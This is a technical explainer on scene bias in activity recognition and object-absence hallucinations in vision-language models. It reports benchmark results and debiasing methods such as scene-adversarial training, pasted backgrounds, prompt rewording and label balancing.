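One problem with relying on a surviving cue is that the classifier can name activities that aren't happening. A ski resort might use a camera to check whether anyone is still on the slope before staff close it for the night. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames taken at dusk show a skier, and the classifier answers "skiing" for all 50, but also for 80% of the 950 empty frames (760). Only 50 of its 810 reports are correct, or about 6%. It would still get a perfect score on a test that used only frames with skiers in them.

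It may also fail when the scene doesn't match the activity, as happened in the conflict tests. In an example from Weinzaepfel and Rogez, a video network misclassified someone practising surfing indoors, with the right kind of board but no sea. The person is in full view and the correct label is on the list, so neither excuse for the classifier's answer on the empty slope applies.

The remaining objection is that an accuracy of 75% on Kinetics can overstate how well a network recognises what people are doing, because the test clips have the same links between scene and activity as the training clips. *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities* (Jacquot, 2020) describes a test of drinking, reading and sitting that was built to reduce such cues. People scored above 90% on all three, while the best models scored 61.7%, 62.8% and 76.8%. Those models' usual benchmark scores would have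 suggested better results, though newer models may do much better.

But models also lose accuracy on ordinary videos when researchers withhold the background, so a developer who bans the cue altogether gives up some of that accuracy.

### Five senses of "spurious"

People may call a cue "spurious" for different reasons. Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang classified, 44% object that a correlation doesn't generalise, 36% that it isn't relevant to the task, 28% that it is harmful and 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Only 4% object that it isn't causal. Some papers raise more than one objection.

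The complaints give different verdicts on the same cue. The table applies them to snow as a cue for "skiing", a racket as a cue for "playing tennis" and the subject's gender as a cue for "cooking":

| Is the cue spurious because it … | Snow | Racket | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| isn't causal? | No, most skiing needs snow | No, it is part of the game | Mostly yes |
| doesn't generalise? | On dry slopes and indoors | Rarely, except in mime or other racket sports | Yes, between countries and kinds of kitchen |
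| isn't relevant to the task? | Depends on the use | Seldom | Nearly always |
| isn't what a person would use? | No | No | Not reliably, since people have stereotypes too |
| is harmful? | Depends on the use | Seldom | Yes |

The verdict in the causal row depends on whether one imagines changing the world or the picture. Bell and Wang describe a popular view that a link is causal if changing one thing changes the other. Snow passes this test in the world, because melting it would stop most skiing, but replacing the snow in a photograph with plastic matting wouldn't change what the person in it is doing. Gender fails more clearly, because a man at the stove is cooking just as much as a woman is, although social custom affects who ends up there.

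The claim that a cue "doesn't generalise" is incomplete unless we know which pictures are meant, because no model can generalise to every possible set. For example, snow is an excellent cue for skiing across Alpine resorts but a poor one at an indoor ski centre. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which pictures they have in mind.

Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat instead of type, the water in the picture would be relevant and the bird's markings would be spurious. The available labels can also determine relevance by accident. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish, where the only correct label is "tench". The angler counts as irrelevant background because ImageNet has no label for anglers.

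Comparing a model with people also requires judgement, because the people tested may not be representative and their habits are not always worth copying. Bell and Wang note that psychologists draw most of their participants from Western, educated and rich societies, often young women at university, and that some findings about visual perception differ in other societies. Reger and colleagues' sample closely fits that description, with 27 women and 26 psychology students among its 30 participants.

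Gender shows why harm needs its own row. If most cooks in every country were women, the correlation would generalise well and improve the average score, but a model that used it would still make more mistakes about men who cook. Bell and Wang make a similar point about image generators that draw nurses as women and chief executives as men. People can reasonably object to this pattern even though it matches the actual workforce.

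### A decision procedure

Since the same cue can be fair in one use and a fault in another, the sensible order is to settle the use first:

1. **State the intended use.** Write down what someone will do with the label and what each kind of mistake would cost.
2. **List the changes the model must withstand.** These are differences from the training data that will occur in that use, or that would be serious if they did. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and intended users should both help to define such tests, which makes sense because the resort's staff know what happens on the slope at dusk and the developer probably doesn't.
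3. **Test those changes**, with a pass mark chosen in advance and real pictures where possible.

Take one classifier and two uses, the slope camera and a program that sorts holiday photographs into albums:

| Change | Photo albums | Slope camera |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the picture | No need to withstand it: an empty piste belongs in the skiing album | Essential: test on real empty frames, with "nobody" as the right answer |
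| Someone on the snow doing something else | Useful, but a mistake costs little | Essential: test on frames of walkers and staff |
| Skier distant or in fog | Useful: test with and without the snow | Essential: test on real frames in bad weather |
| Skiing without snow | Useful if customers visit indoor centres | Irrelevant while the slope has snow |

Snow is fair evidence in the albums, and a high Background-Only Ratio is no cause for concern there. Relying on snow is risky for the camera, and it is also useless because snow is in every frame and can't help tell a frame with a skier from one without.

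A background-only test is still worth running before writing the list. If the classifier keeps the same label on most pictures after the person is removed, the list should include pictures of a fully visible person doing an activity that doesn't match the scene. The list still needs these pictures if the label usually changes, because the mask itself may have changed the label even though the classifier depends heavily on the scene.

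Passing the test shows only that the camera's classifier can handle the changes on the list. If the resort opens the slope to mountain bikers in summer, the camera will need another test.

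## Testing models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes pictures or video together with a question and replies in text. A classifier has to name an activity even for an empty ski slope, but a vision-language model can answer that nobody is there. If it describes a skier on the empty slope, it has made a factual error, usually called a hallucination. The original label is therefore the wrong answer when a vision-language model is given the background-only test. The result also depends heavily on how the tester words the question.

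### Yes, no and "none of these"

The simplest test is a yes-or-no question such as "Is someone skiing in this video?" But many of these models tend to answer yes whatever the picture shows, a problem called *yes-bias*. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, answered yes more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half the answers should be yes.

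The bias towards yes varies a lot between tests, and it was only slight when the questions were about whether an object was in a photograph. *CAST* (2026) reports that the same model wrongly answered yes for 274 of 1,500 absent objects and no for 140 of 1,500 present ones.

The bias may arise because developers fine-tune the models on instructions where the right answer is mostly yes, an explanation *CAST* takes from earlier work. Chan and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network. They found that LLaVA-1.5 gives much of its attention to the text before the picture, though that text carries little information. In the last quarter of the layers, they shifted that attention to the picture and the question. This reduced the bias, usually by more than boosting attention to the picture alone. Both explanations could be right, since training produces the attention pattern.

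A model that always answers yes will get every question about an absent skier wrong, whether or not the video shows snow. The usual remedy is to ask two questions about each video, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no, and to give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers yes then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

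Multiple choice avoids yes-or-no answers, but the options have to include "none of these", or the model has to pick an activity, as a classifier does. An open request such as "Describe the video" doesn't mention any activity. Researchers then have to check each description for a claim that the activity happened, and they mostly use another language model to do this.

Results from different question formats are hard to compare. Even with text-only models, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning a question into yes-or-no form significantly changed the answers in English, German and Polish.

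### Empty scenes

In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced UNSCENE, a benchmark that includes real footage of empty places and so avoids the problems of editing people out. They collected 1,320 YouTube videos by hand. Of these, 601 show a scene with nobody in it, such as a snowy mountain, and 719 show an activity in an unusual place, such as someone kicking a ball on a basketball court.

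To write the misleading questions, they gave GPT-4 only the name of the scene or the activity and asked what would normally go with it. For the basketball court it suggested dunking and lay-ups, among others. Each empty video has two questions about actions. Each unusual video has two about the action and two about the scene. A model scores only if it answers both questions of a pair correctly. These are the scores, in per cent:

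| Model | Empty scene | Unusual scene: action | Unusual scene: place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.31 | 5.84 | 5.98 |
| VideoChat | 33.61 | 22.11 | 24.20 |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.66 | 22.53 | 23.37 |
| VideoChat2 | 30.78 | 42.00 | 51.04 |
| ST-LLM | 24.79 | 44.37 | 36.30 |
| MASH-VLM | 54.91 | 38.39 | 80.25 |

On empty scenes, the best of the five earlier models beat a coin toss by less than 9 points. Chat-UniVi scored 6.66%, which is too low to come from guessing. It probably tended to give the same answer to both questions, so its score doesn't mean that it "saw" people in 93% of the empty videos. Pairing the questions stops a model biased towards "yes" from getting credit, but it doesn't separate that bias from a real mistake about the scene.

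In the open-ended version, Bae and colleagues asked each model to describe the video in detail, and GPT-3.5 scored how well the description matched the label "no action" on a scale from 0 to 5. On empty scenes, the earlier models averaged between 1.7 and 2.9, and MASH-VLM averaged 3.5. So the earlier models also did poorly when no question prompted a yes, although we can't tell from these averages how many descriptions contained an invented person.

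Bae and colleagues' own model, MASH-VLM, differs from the others in how it handles two kinds of visual token (a list of numbers that represents one piece of the input). Its spatial tokens average the video over time and describe what is where. Its temporal tokens average over each frame and describe how the video changes. In an ordinary language model, attention can pass information between the two kinds, so information about the snow can mix with information about movement. MASH-VLM blocks attention between them but still lets information from both reach the words of the question.

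The second change is to how tokens are numbered. Models of this type number their tokens in order, and they may give more weight to the visual tokens closest to the words of the question. MASH-VLM gives spatial and temporal tokens matching position numbers in half of the position code and keeps the ordinary numbering in the other half.

Averaged over the table's three columns, the model scored 42.10% with neither change, 45.36% with attention blocked in both directions, and 57.85% with the new position numbers as well. Blocking only one direction made no difference. Most of the gain came from the new position numbers, although blocking attention is the change designed to keep scene and action apart.

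The gain is also uneven. MASH-VLM is much better than the earlier models at recognising that a scene is empty and at naming an unexpected place, but VideoChat2 and ST-LLM are both better at recognising an unexpected action. Withholding the temporal tokens lowered MASH-VLM's score on empty scenes only from 54.91% to 49.75%, whereas withholding the spatial tokens lowered it to 31.27%. A single frame is enough to see that a mountain is empty, so a model can do well on empty scenes without having learned much about movement.

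### Plausible actions that never happen

The models in that table are old. In July 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer open models in *MoHallBench*, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test videos show a person who isn't doing the action in the question. For example, the person might be in a kitchen but not cooking.

To choose absent actions that a scene makes plausible, they used Charades, a collection of videos of people doing everyday things at home. They counted how often each action *a* occurs in each scene *s*, written N(s, a), and calculated

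P(a | s) = N(s, a) / total number of actions recorded in scene s

This is the action's share of everything people do in that scene. But some actions have a high share everywhere, so they also calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares that share with the action's share across all scenes:

PMI(s, a) = ln( P(a | s) / P(a) )

Cooking makes up 3.9% of the actions in kitchens and about 0.6% of actions overall, which gives a PMI of 1.84. A PMI of zero would mean cooking was no more common in kitchens than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues chose absent actions with a high share and a positive PMI.

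Each question had two forms, roughly "Does the video show someone cooking?" and "Does the video show no one cooking?" Averaged over both forms, accuracy across the ten models ranged from 78% to 92% when the action was present and from 39% to 73% when it was absent. Guessing would give 50%.

The separate results for each form are more revealing. These are the accuracies of five of the models, in per cent. The last column is the share of cases where all four answers were right:

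| Model | Ordinary question, action shown | Ordinary question, action absent | Reversed question, action shown | Reversed question, action absent | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM | 84.9 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 60.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.8 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 |
| InternVL3 | 95.4 | 52.7 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 100.0 | 11.6 | 80.5 | 66.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61.8 | 85.7 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

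Qwen2-VL reported 88% of the absent actions when asked the ordinary question, but only 34% when asked the reversed one. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, answered no to almost every reversed question, whatever the video showed. Qwen2.5-VL would rank first of the ten models if a tester asked only the ordinary question about absent actions, but it ranks last when all four answers have to be right.

So the bias isn't always towards yes, even within one family of models. *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards yes on a different benchmark. "Does the video show no one cooking?" is also an awkward question, and some of the errors may come from the negation rather than the video.

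### Does the scene cause the error?

If models invent actions because of the scene, they should do so more often when the action is more typical of it. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL by sorting the absent actions into four groups by their share of the scene's actions. Its accuracy in each group, in per cent, was:

| Share of the scene's actions | Ordinary question | Reversed question | Average |
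|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6% | 89.4 | 43.0 | 66.2 |
| 1.6% to 3.1% | 68.9 | 43.7 | 56.3 |
| 3.1% to 4.7% | 62.6 | 32.6 | 47.6 |
| 4.7% to 6.3% | 47.6 | 49.6 | 48.6 |

The average fell from 66.2% to 48.6%, entirely because of the ordinary question, where the error rate rose from about 11% to 52%. The reversed question showed no steady trend, so the average understates how much the scene affects answers to the ordinary question.

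Among actions that make up a high share of the scene's total, Qwen3-VL was right 66.6% of the time when the PMI was high, 60.6% when it was in the middle and 41.7% when it was low. Actions with a high share and a low PMI are ones that people do everywhere, such as picking something up or putting it down. The model was therefore more likely to invent these common actions than the ones that distinguish a kitchen from a bedroom.

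Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs stronger visual evidence to report a distinctive action like cooking than to report picking something up, which fits almost any video. The labels may also be incomplete. An annotator could easily have missed someone briefly putting down a cup, in which case the action the model seemed to invent was real. Under either explanation, a model that reports an unlabelled action in a kitchen isn't necessarily inferring it from the kitchen.

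Showing the model more frames doesn't solve the problem. In a related test, where an object in the video made the absent action plausible, going from 2 frames to 128 raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on real actions from 31.9% to 76.4% but lowered its accuracy on absent ones from 73.8% to 43.9%. The model reported actions more often, whether or not they had happened.

In the multiple-choice version, all ten models chose the absent action that suited the scene (5% to 23%) more often than a random absent action (3% to 9%). "None of these" was an option but never correct, because the real action was always listed too.

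In another part of the benchmark, "none of these" was the correct answer. The video looked very similar to one that showed a particular action, but did not show that action itself. The options were the missing action, two random ones and "none of these". Qwen3-VL chose "none of these" 20.4% of the time and the missing action 78.6% of the time. Molmo 2 chose "none of these" 2.8% of the time and the missing action 93.5% of the time.

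### Dives that stop in mid-air

Chen and colleagues found the worst errors in videos of sports with a predictable ending. They chose eleven such sports, including diving, the long jump and the javelin, and cut each video before the ending. Then they asked whether the video showed the diver entering the water, the jumper landing or the athlete letting go of the javelin.

For diving, they also varied the point of the cut. This is how often Qwen3-VL correctly answered that the video showed no entry into the water, in per cent:

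| Part of the dive shown | Ordinary question | Average of both forms |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| First 20% | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| First 30% | 13.9 | 27.6 |
| First 40% | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| First 50% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| First 70% | 0.0 | 0.5 |

By the halfway point, the model reported an entry into the water in 99.9% of the videos, though none had shown one. The scene can't be the main cause, because it is much the same at the 10% point, when the model is usually right. The change between the two points is the diver's takeoff. The beginning of an action can therefore be a residual cue for its end, and masking the background would not remove that cue.

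Free descriptions contained fewer of these errors. Across the eleven sports, Qwen3-VL answered yes to the ordinary question about the missing ending in 96% of cases, but mentioned or implied the ending in 57% of its descriptions. Across all ten models, the rate in descriptions ranged from 5.7% for Tarsier2 to 66.8% for Qwen2-VL. The direct question names the ending and may prompt the model to assume it. There are no human scores for comparison, but it seems very unlikely that many people would report a splash in half of the videos when they hadn't seen one.

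Training a model to write fuller descriptions may make things worse. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned models on detailed captions of actions. The models wrote longer and more specific descriptions, which often got the surroundings right and the action wrong. The researchers blame the same shortcut that classifiers learn, since a scene stays in view for the whole video and is easier to match with words than a brief movement. They illustrate the problem mainly with examples, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

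### Larger models

We can't infer how larger models behave from results for small open ones. In *No Place to Hide*, published in June 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues ran tests that included several commercial models from 2024 and 2025. They generated 1,000 pairs of videos with nearly the same background but different events, such as a woman folding a dress and a woman choosing one, so a model can't use the background to tell the two videos apart.

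Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% on the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5-mini 29% and people 74%. Both models were clearly worse than people, but the human score suggests that some of the generated videos or questions were unclear.

In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (May 2026), Wen, Madinei and Eckstein compared people with 19 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used inpainting to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs of busy scenes, which produced 1,306 edited versions. People and models then described each picture in a sentence. No person saw two versions of the same scene.

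To measure how much an object mattered, they converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

importance of an object = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with and without it

An object's importance can be measured by comparing descriptions of a scene with and without it. If removing a fishing rod changes "people fishing" to "a pile of rubbish", the similarity is low and the rod was important. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, and the models agreed with people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Removing a large, central or high-contrast object changed the models' descriptions more than people's, while whether the object was a person had less effect on the models' descriptions.

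Wen and colleagues point out that this last result has two possible explanations. The models may have invented people in the edited pictures, or they may have mentioned people less in the first place. The experiment is also a poor test for invented people. The edits removed one object at a time, so a crowd would have lost only one member. The instruction also began "Make your best guess of what might be happening in this scene", so "skiing" could be a reasonable answer for an empty slope.

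The comparison seems sound because people had the same instruction as the models. Wen and colleagues also repeated the model tests with a second inpainting program. They had first used Nano Banana 2, an image generator from Google, and then remade all 1,306 pictures with MAT, an older network of a different type that leaves more visible flaws. The models still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and still responded less than people did to the removal of a person. The result is therefore unlikely to be caused by the peculiarities of one inpainting program.

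### Missing handlebars

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models with *MissingBench-Verified*, a benchmark about objects rather than activities. They removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from each of 452 photographs. They asked the models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, and asked the same question about the original photographs.

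They ran nine models on 3 and 4 October 2026. The last column gives the results after they told each model that an object detector had failed to find the part and asked it to reconsider. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Part present | Part removed | Part removed, after the detector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 60.4 | 76.3 |
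| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 62.6 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 46.2 | 61.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 | 59.7 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 57.7 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.6 | |

The models nearly always recognised parts that were present, but reported 30% to 60% of the missing parts as visible. They called missing parts "clearly visible" more often than hard to see. All nine models were wrong on 73 of the pictures. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers redid any edit that most annotators got wrong.

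Every model made fewer errors with the detector's report, but between 44% and 85% of each model's errors remained. Some of the improvement may also come from asking the model to reconsider its answer. The researchers gave the report only for edited pictures, where it was true, so we don't know how often a false report would cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

In this test, unlike the one with the dives, naming the missing part in the question explains little of the failure. Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every visible part, without naming any in the question. The models left the missing part off the list 51% to 80% of the time, but they also left off 10% to 14% of the parts that were present. Subtracting those omissions gives 40% to 67%. These rates are close to the results for the direct question, and the models rank in the same order.

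These results only suggest how recent models would handle a picture with the person removed, but they are the best evidence available. A bicycle almost always has a handlebar, while many photographs show a ski slope with nobody on it, so an empty slope should be easier to accept. A person is also usually larger than a handlebar. Stronger models from the same companies may do better than these nine.

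Luo and colleagues also looked for the source of the error in Qwen3-VL, the small open model from the dives, which was right about only 29% of the missing parts. From the second layer onwards, a linear probe on the model's internal states scored 0.89 to 0.94 at telling edited pictures from originals, compared with 0.82 for the model's immediate answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This could mean that the model detects the missing part but fails to use that information.

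But the probe may have learned to recognise edited pictures, regardless of what was missing from them. A probe that used an area far from the missing part scored the same as one that used the part's former position (0.73). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. Telling Qwen3-VL that it was a careful visual inspector and asking it to think step by step raised the share of missing parts it detected from 29% to 46%. It also overlooked parts that were present more often, as its error rate on the original photographs rose from 3% to 7.5%.

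## Changing the training and testing again

If a classifier relies on the scene because scenes and labels go together in its training data, breaking that link should make it rely on the scene less. Reducing scene bias this way therefore also tests whether the link is the cause, as long as the tests afterwards measure how much the classifier relies on the scene and not just what the remedy trained it to do.

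### Unlearning the scene

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, added two losses to the ordinary one. For the scene loss, they attached a scene classifier to the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the activity. The scene classifier learns to name the place, while the rest of the network changes its features to make that harder:

network's loss = activity loss − 0.5 × scene loss

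Kinetics has no scene labels, so they used the guesses of another network that had learned to recognise 365 kinds of place.

The mask loss uses copies of the videos in which a box of the frame's average colour covers each person. On these copies, training rewards the network for high entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is highest when every label gets the same probability. With the 200 activities in this experiment, the classifier should ideally give each one, including "swimming", a probability of 0.5% when shown an image of a pool with the swimmer covered.

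The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where chance is 0.3%. This may overstate how much scene information the network lost, because a new classifier trained on the finished features might find scene information that the old one missed. A network could also satisfy the mask loss by learning to make uncertain predictions whenever it detects a box, while still using the pool whenever the swimmer is visible. It would then do very well on a background-only test with the same boxes, but its behaviour on ordinary videos would be unchanged.

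Choi and colleagues tested the network by transfer instead, which avoids the loophole. They trained it further on three other datasets, with and without the two losses in the initial training. The last two columns of this table express the gain as a percentage of the old accuracy and as a percentage of the old errors:

| Dataset | Scene bias (*RESOUND*) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain relative to accuracy | Errors removed |
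|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 1.26 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 14% | 3% |
| HMDB51 | 2.92 | 53.6% | 56.7% | 6% | 7% |
| UCF101 | 4.09 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1% | 6% |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets. On HMDB51, the mask loss alone raised accuracy to 55.1% and the scene loss alone raised it to 56.2%, so both seem to help.

Choi and colleagues also report that the relative gain is larger where scene bias is lower, with a correlation of −0.896. This could be because the network learned to use people more, but it could also be because the datasets with less scene bias have lower accuracy, so the same gain in percentage points is a larger relative gain. Diving48 improved the least when measured by errors removed. The correlation is also based on seven data points, six of which are splits of the same two datasets.

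The method did less well in a later test by Li and colleagues, who pasted people from videos onto backgrounds of photographs, generated pictures or wavy stripes. They applied it to two networks on each of three datasets. Accuracy on the pasted videos fell in five of the six cases, by 0.4 to 5.7 points, and rose by 0.6 points in the other. They used the method to train the final classifier directly, which differs slightly from what Choi and colleagues did. Still, a method that helps features transfer slightly better does not necessarily make a classifier more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds.

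### Cutting out the background, or scrambling it

Zhou and colleagues tried blunter fixes on the SlowOnly model, which they trained from scratch on the 50 Kinetics activities that also appear in the mimed clips. One version received only the cut-out person in both training and testing. Another processed the original video and the cut-out in separate branches that merged partway through. A third, called Weighted Focus, learned a number α between −1 and 1 for each video, then multiplied its internal values by 1 + α where the person was and by 1 − α everywhere else.

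They also made a second copy of every training video, with the person pasted onto a random photograph of a place, and trained the networks again on both copies. The results, in per cent, were:

| Network | Ordinary videos | Swaps: person's activity | Swaps: background's activity | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 49.93 | 9.62 | 23.42 | 6.87 |
| Cut-out person only | 23.46 | 23.34 | 2.09 | 9.54 |
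| Two branches | 51.51 | 12.80 | 19.80 | 8.28 |
| Weighted Focus | 52.03 | 12.80 | 19.64 | 7.85 |
| SlowOnly, with pasted videos | 46.56 | 14.73 | 14.41 | 10.24 |
| Two branches, with pasted videos | 42.98 | 23.18 | 8.57 | 10.94 |
| Weighted Focus, with pasted videos | 23.86 | 22.54 | 1.85 | 10.10 |

The network given only the person can't use the background, so its background error is about 2%, the chance rate for 50 labels. It also does equally well on ordinary and swapped videos, because its input is the same kind of cut-out in both. But its accuracy on ordinary videos is less than half of SlowOnly's.

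The two-branch network and Weighted Focus improved slightly on every measure. They correctly classified about 40 and 50 more of the 2,485 ordinary test videos, respectively, and their background error was still about 20%.

SlowOnly trained with pasted videos is the best test of the cause, because the network is the same and only the data changed. Its background error fell by 9 points, and its accuracy on ordinary videos fell by about 3. There was no reason to expect the error to fall to chance, because half of the training videos were still the originals, where the scene predicted the label.

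Action-Swap videos are also pasted, so the network could have learned to rely less on the background only when it detects the rough edge of a cut-out. But the mimed clips have no such edges, and SlowOnly's accuracy on them also rose, from about 49 of the 713 clips to 73. The change in the data therefore probably did reduce reliance on the scene, though perhaps by less than the Action-Swap results suggest.

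The researchers designed Weighted Focus to balance cues from the person and the background. After training on pasted videos, though, it scores almost the same as the network that sees only the person. Training had presumably pushed α close to 1, which multiplies the background by almost zero.

### Asking the model to ignore the background

Retraining a large vision-language model is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues tried changing the question instead. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, swapped videos with five possible answers. They wrote some prompts by hand, and had GPT-4.1 write 20 more, telling it after each one how well the prompt had worked. They scored the prompts on videos that they had not used for this feedback:

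| Prompt | Person's activity | Background's activity | The three others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the action being performed?" | 39.14% | 51.40% | 9.46% |
| Same, with "a video of a human" before each option | 33.93% | 46.65% | 19.42% |
| Hand-written: consider only the person | 40.92% | 46.99% | 12.09% |
| Hand-written: consider only the background | 35.82% | 52.95% | 11.23% |
| Best automatic prompt | 46.70% | 41.55% | 11.75% |

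The best automatic prompt began "Ignore where the video takes place". It lowered background error by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as the hand-written one, without any retraining. Part of the model's reliance on the background therefore depends on how the prompt is worded.

The second row shows why background error needs to be read alongside a second measure. Putting "a video of a human" before each option lowered the error by almost 5 points, but the model mostly switched to unrelated answers and named the person's activity less often.

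Prompting has limits. When told to consider only the background, the model still named the person's activity 36% of the time, so it was hardly following the instruction. The automatic prompts didn't get steadily better. Ten of them scored between 45% and 47% on the person's activity, and the other ten scored between 39% and 41%. All eight that opened with "Ignore" or "Disregard" were in the better group, but so were two that opened differently. It would have been hard to tell which prompts would work just by reading them, so a developer has to test the exact wording.

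### Why balancing the labels may not be enough

Another remedy is to collect or select the data so that the unwanted feature is equally common with every label. Wang and colleagues tried this with gender in imSitu. They discarded pictures until each verb had nearly equal numbers of men and women, then trained a classifier to name the verb.

To check the result, they trained a second, small network to predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman. One version was given only the correct verb, and the other was given the classifier's scores for all the verbs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

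| | Gender guessed from correct verb | Gender guessed from classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 68.26% | 76.93% |
| Balanced data | 53.99% | 74.83% |

Balancing removed almost all the information about gender from the labels, but it made very little difference to the classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that nobody labelled. Suppose children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset. A classifier can learn to treat children as a sign of cooking, and will then give women higher scores for "cooking" even though equal numbers of men and women cook in its training pictures.

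The gap between 54% and 75% is partly an artefact, because a full list of scores contains more information about a picture than a single verb. Even a classifier with no gender bias would probably reveal something about the person through its scores. The small fall from 76.93% to 74.83% is more convincing, since both figures come from scores.

The same thing could easily happen with scenes. A developer might collect as many clips of people walking on snow as of people skiing on it, so that snow no longer predicts "skiing". But ski lifts and piste markers would still predict "skiing", unless the walkers were filmed on a piste too.

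Wang and colleagues had more success with the method Choi and colleagues used for scenes, which trains the features so that a second network can't predict gender from them. On the original data, this lowered the figure from 76.93% to 62.65%, while the classifier's mean average precision fell only from 41.02% to 38.91%. Balancing had lowered that precision to 34.63%, at least partly because it threw away 40% of the training pictures.

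### Whac-A-Mole

When a remedy does remove a cue, the network has to rely on something else, which may not be the feature the developer intended. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The network must tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

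They measured how far accuracy falls below its ordinary level when the background is wrong, when the object is wrong, and when both are. One of the remedies they tested discards training pictures until the chosen cue is equally common with both kinds of car. In this table, a negative drop means that accuracy rose:

| Cue balanced | Ordinary accuracy | Drop: wrong background | Drop: wrong object | Drop: both wrong |
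|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the background stopped the network from relying on it, but more than tripled the drop in accuracy caused by a mismatched object. Balancing the object roughly quadrupled the drop caused by a mismatched background. This happens because, once the background is uninformative, the object still matches the car in 95% of the remaining pictures and is probably easier to learn than the car's shape. Three other remedies that used labels for one cue also made the network rely more on the other, though in one of them the increase was small.

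Balancing both cues avoids the problem but greatly reduces accuracy, because the developer has to cut every combination of cues down to the size of the rarest, which leaves about 1% of the pictures. Another remedy kept 89.0% accuracy with no drop above 2.2 points. Like balancing, it needs labels for both cues, and few real datasets have labels for even one.

Some methods avoid the need for shortcut labels by training a network briefly and treating whatever it learns first as the shortcut. On UrbanCars, the network learned the background first and the object slightly later, so the outcome depends on when the developer stops training. When one such method, EIIL, used a network trained for one pass through the data, the remaining accuracy drop was 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object. With two passes, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8, so the method had mainly reduced reliance on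 the object instead of the background.

The researchers' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds, and another layer that sets how much weight each of those layers gets. It kept 96.7% accuracy, with drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need labels for each picture, but the developer has to know which cues to alter, so it doesn't protect against cues nobody has noticed.

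The same team found a previously unnoticed cue in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Their evidence that remedies backfire is weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. For example, training with altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points, but the class has only 50 test pictures, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

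Some cues probably compete more strongly than others. *MiMu* (2025) reports that networks relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks, and that training with both reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

### Swimsuits and guitars

In activity recognition, when one shortcut is removed, the next one a network uses is often on the person. Training on people pasted onto random backgrounds makes the pool useless for recognising swimming, but the network can still use the swimsuit.

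Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing their pasted videos with the frozen versions, which repeat a single frame. A network that relies on movement should do well on the moving version and badly on the frozen one. Their own remedy, *StillMix*, works in three steps:

1. Train a network to name the activity from single frames, so that it can't use movement.
2. Collect the frames about which it is most confident.
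3. Blend these frames into training videos of any activity, keeping each video's own label.

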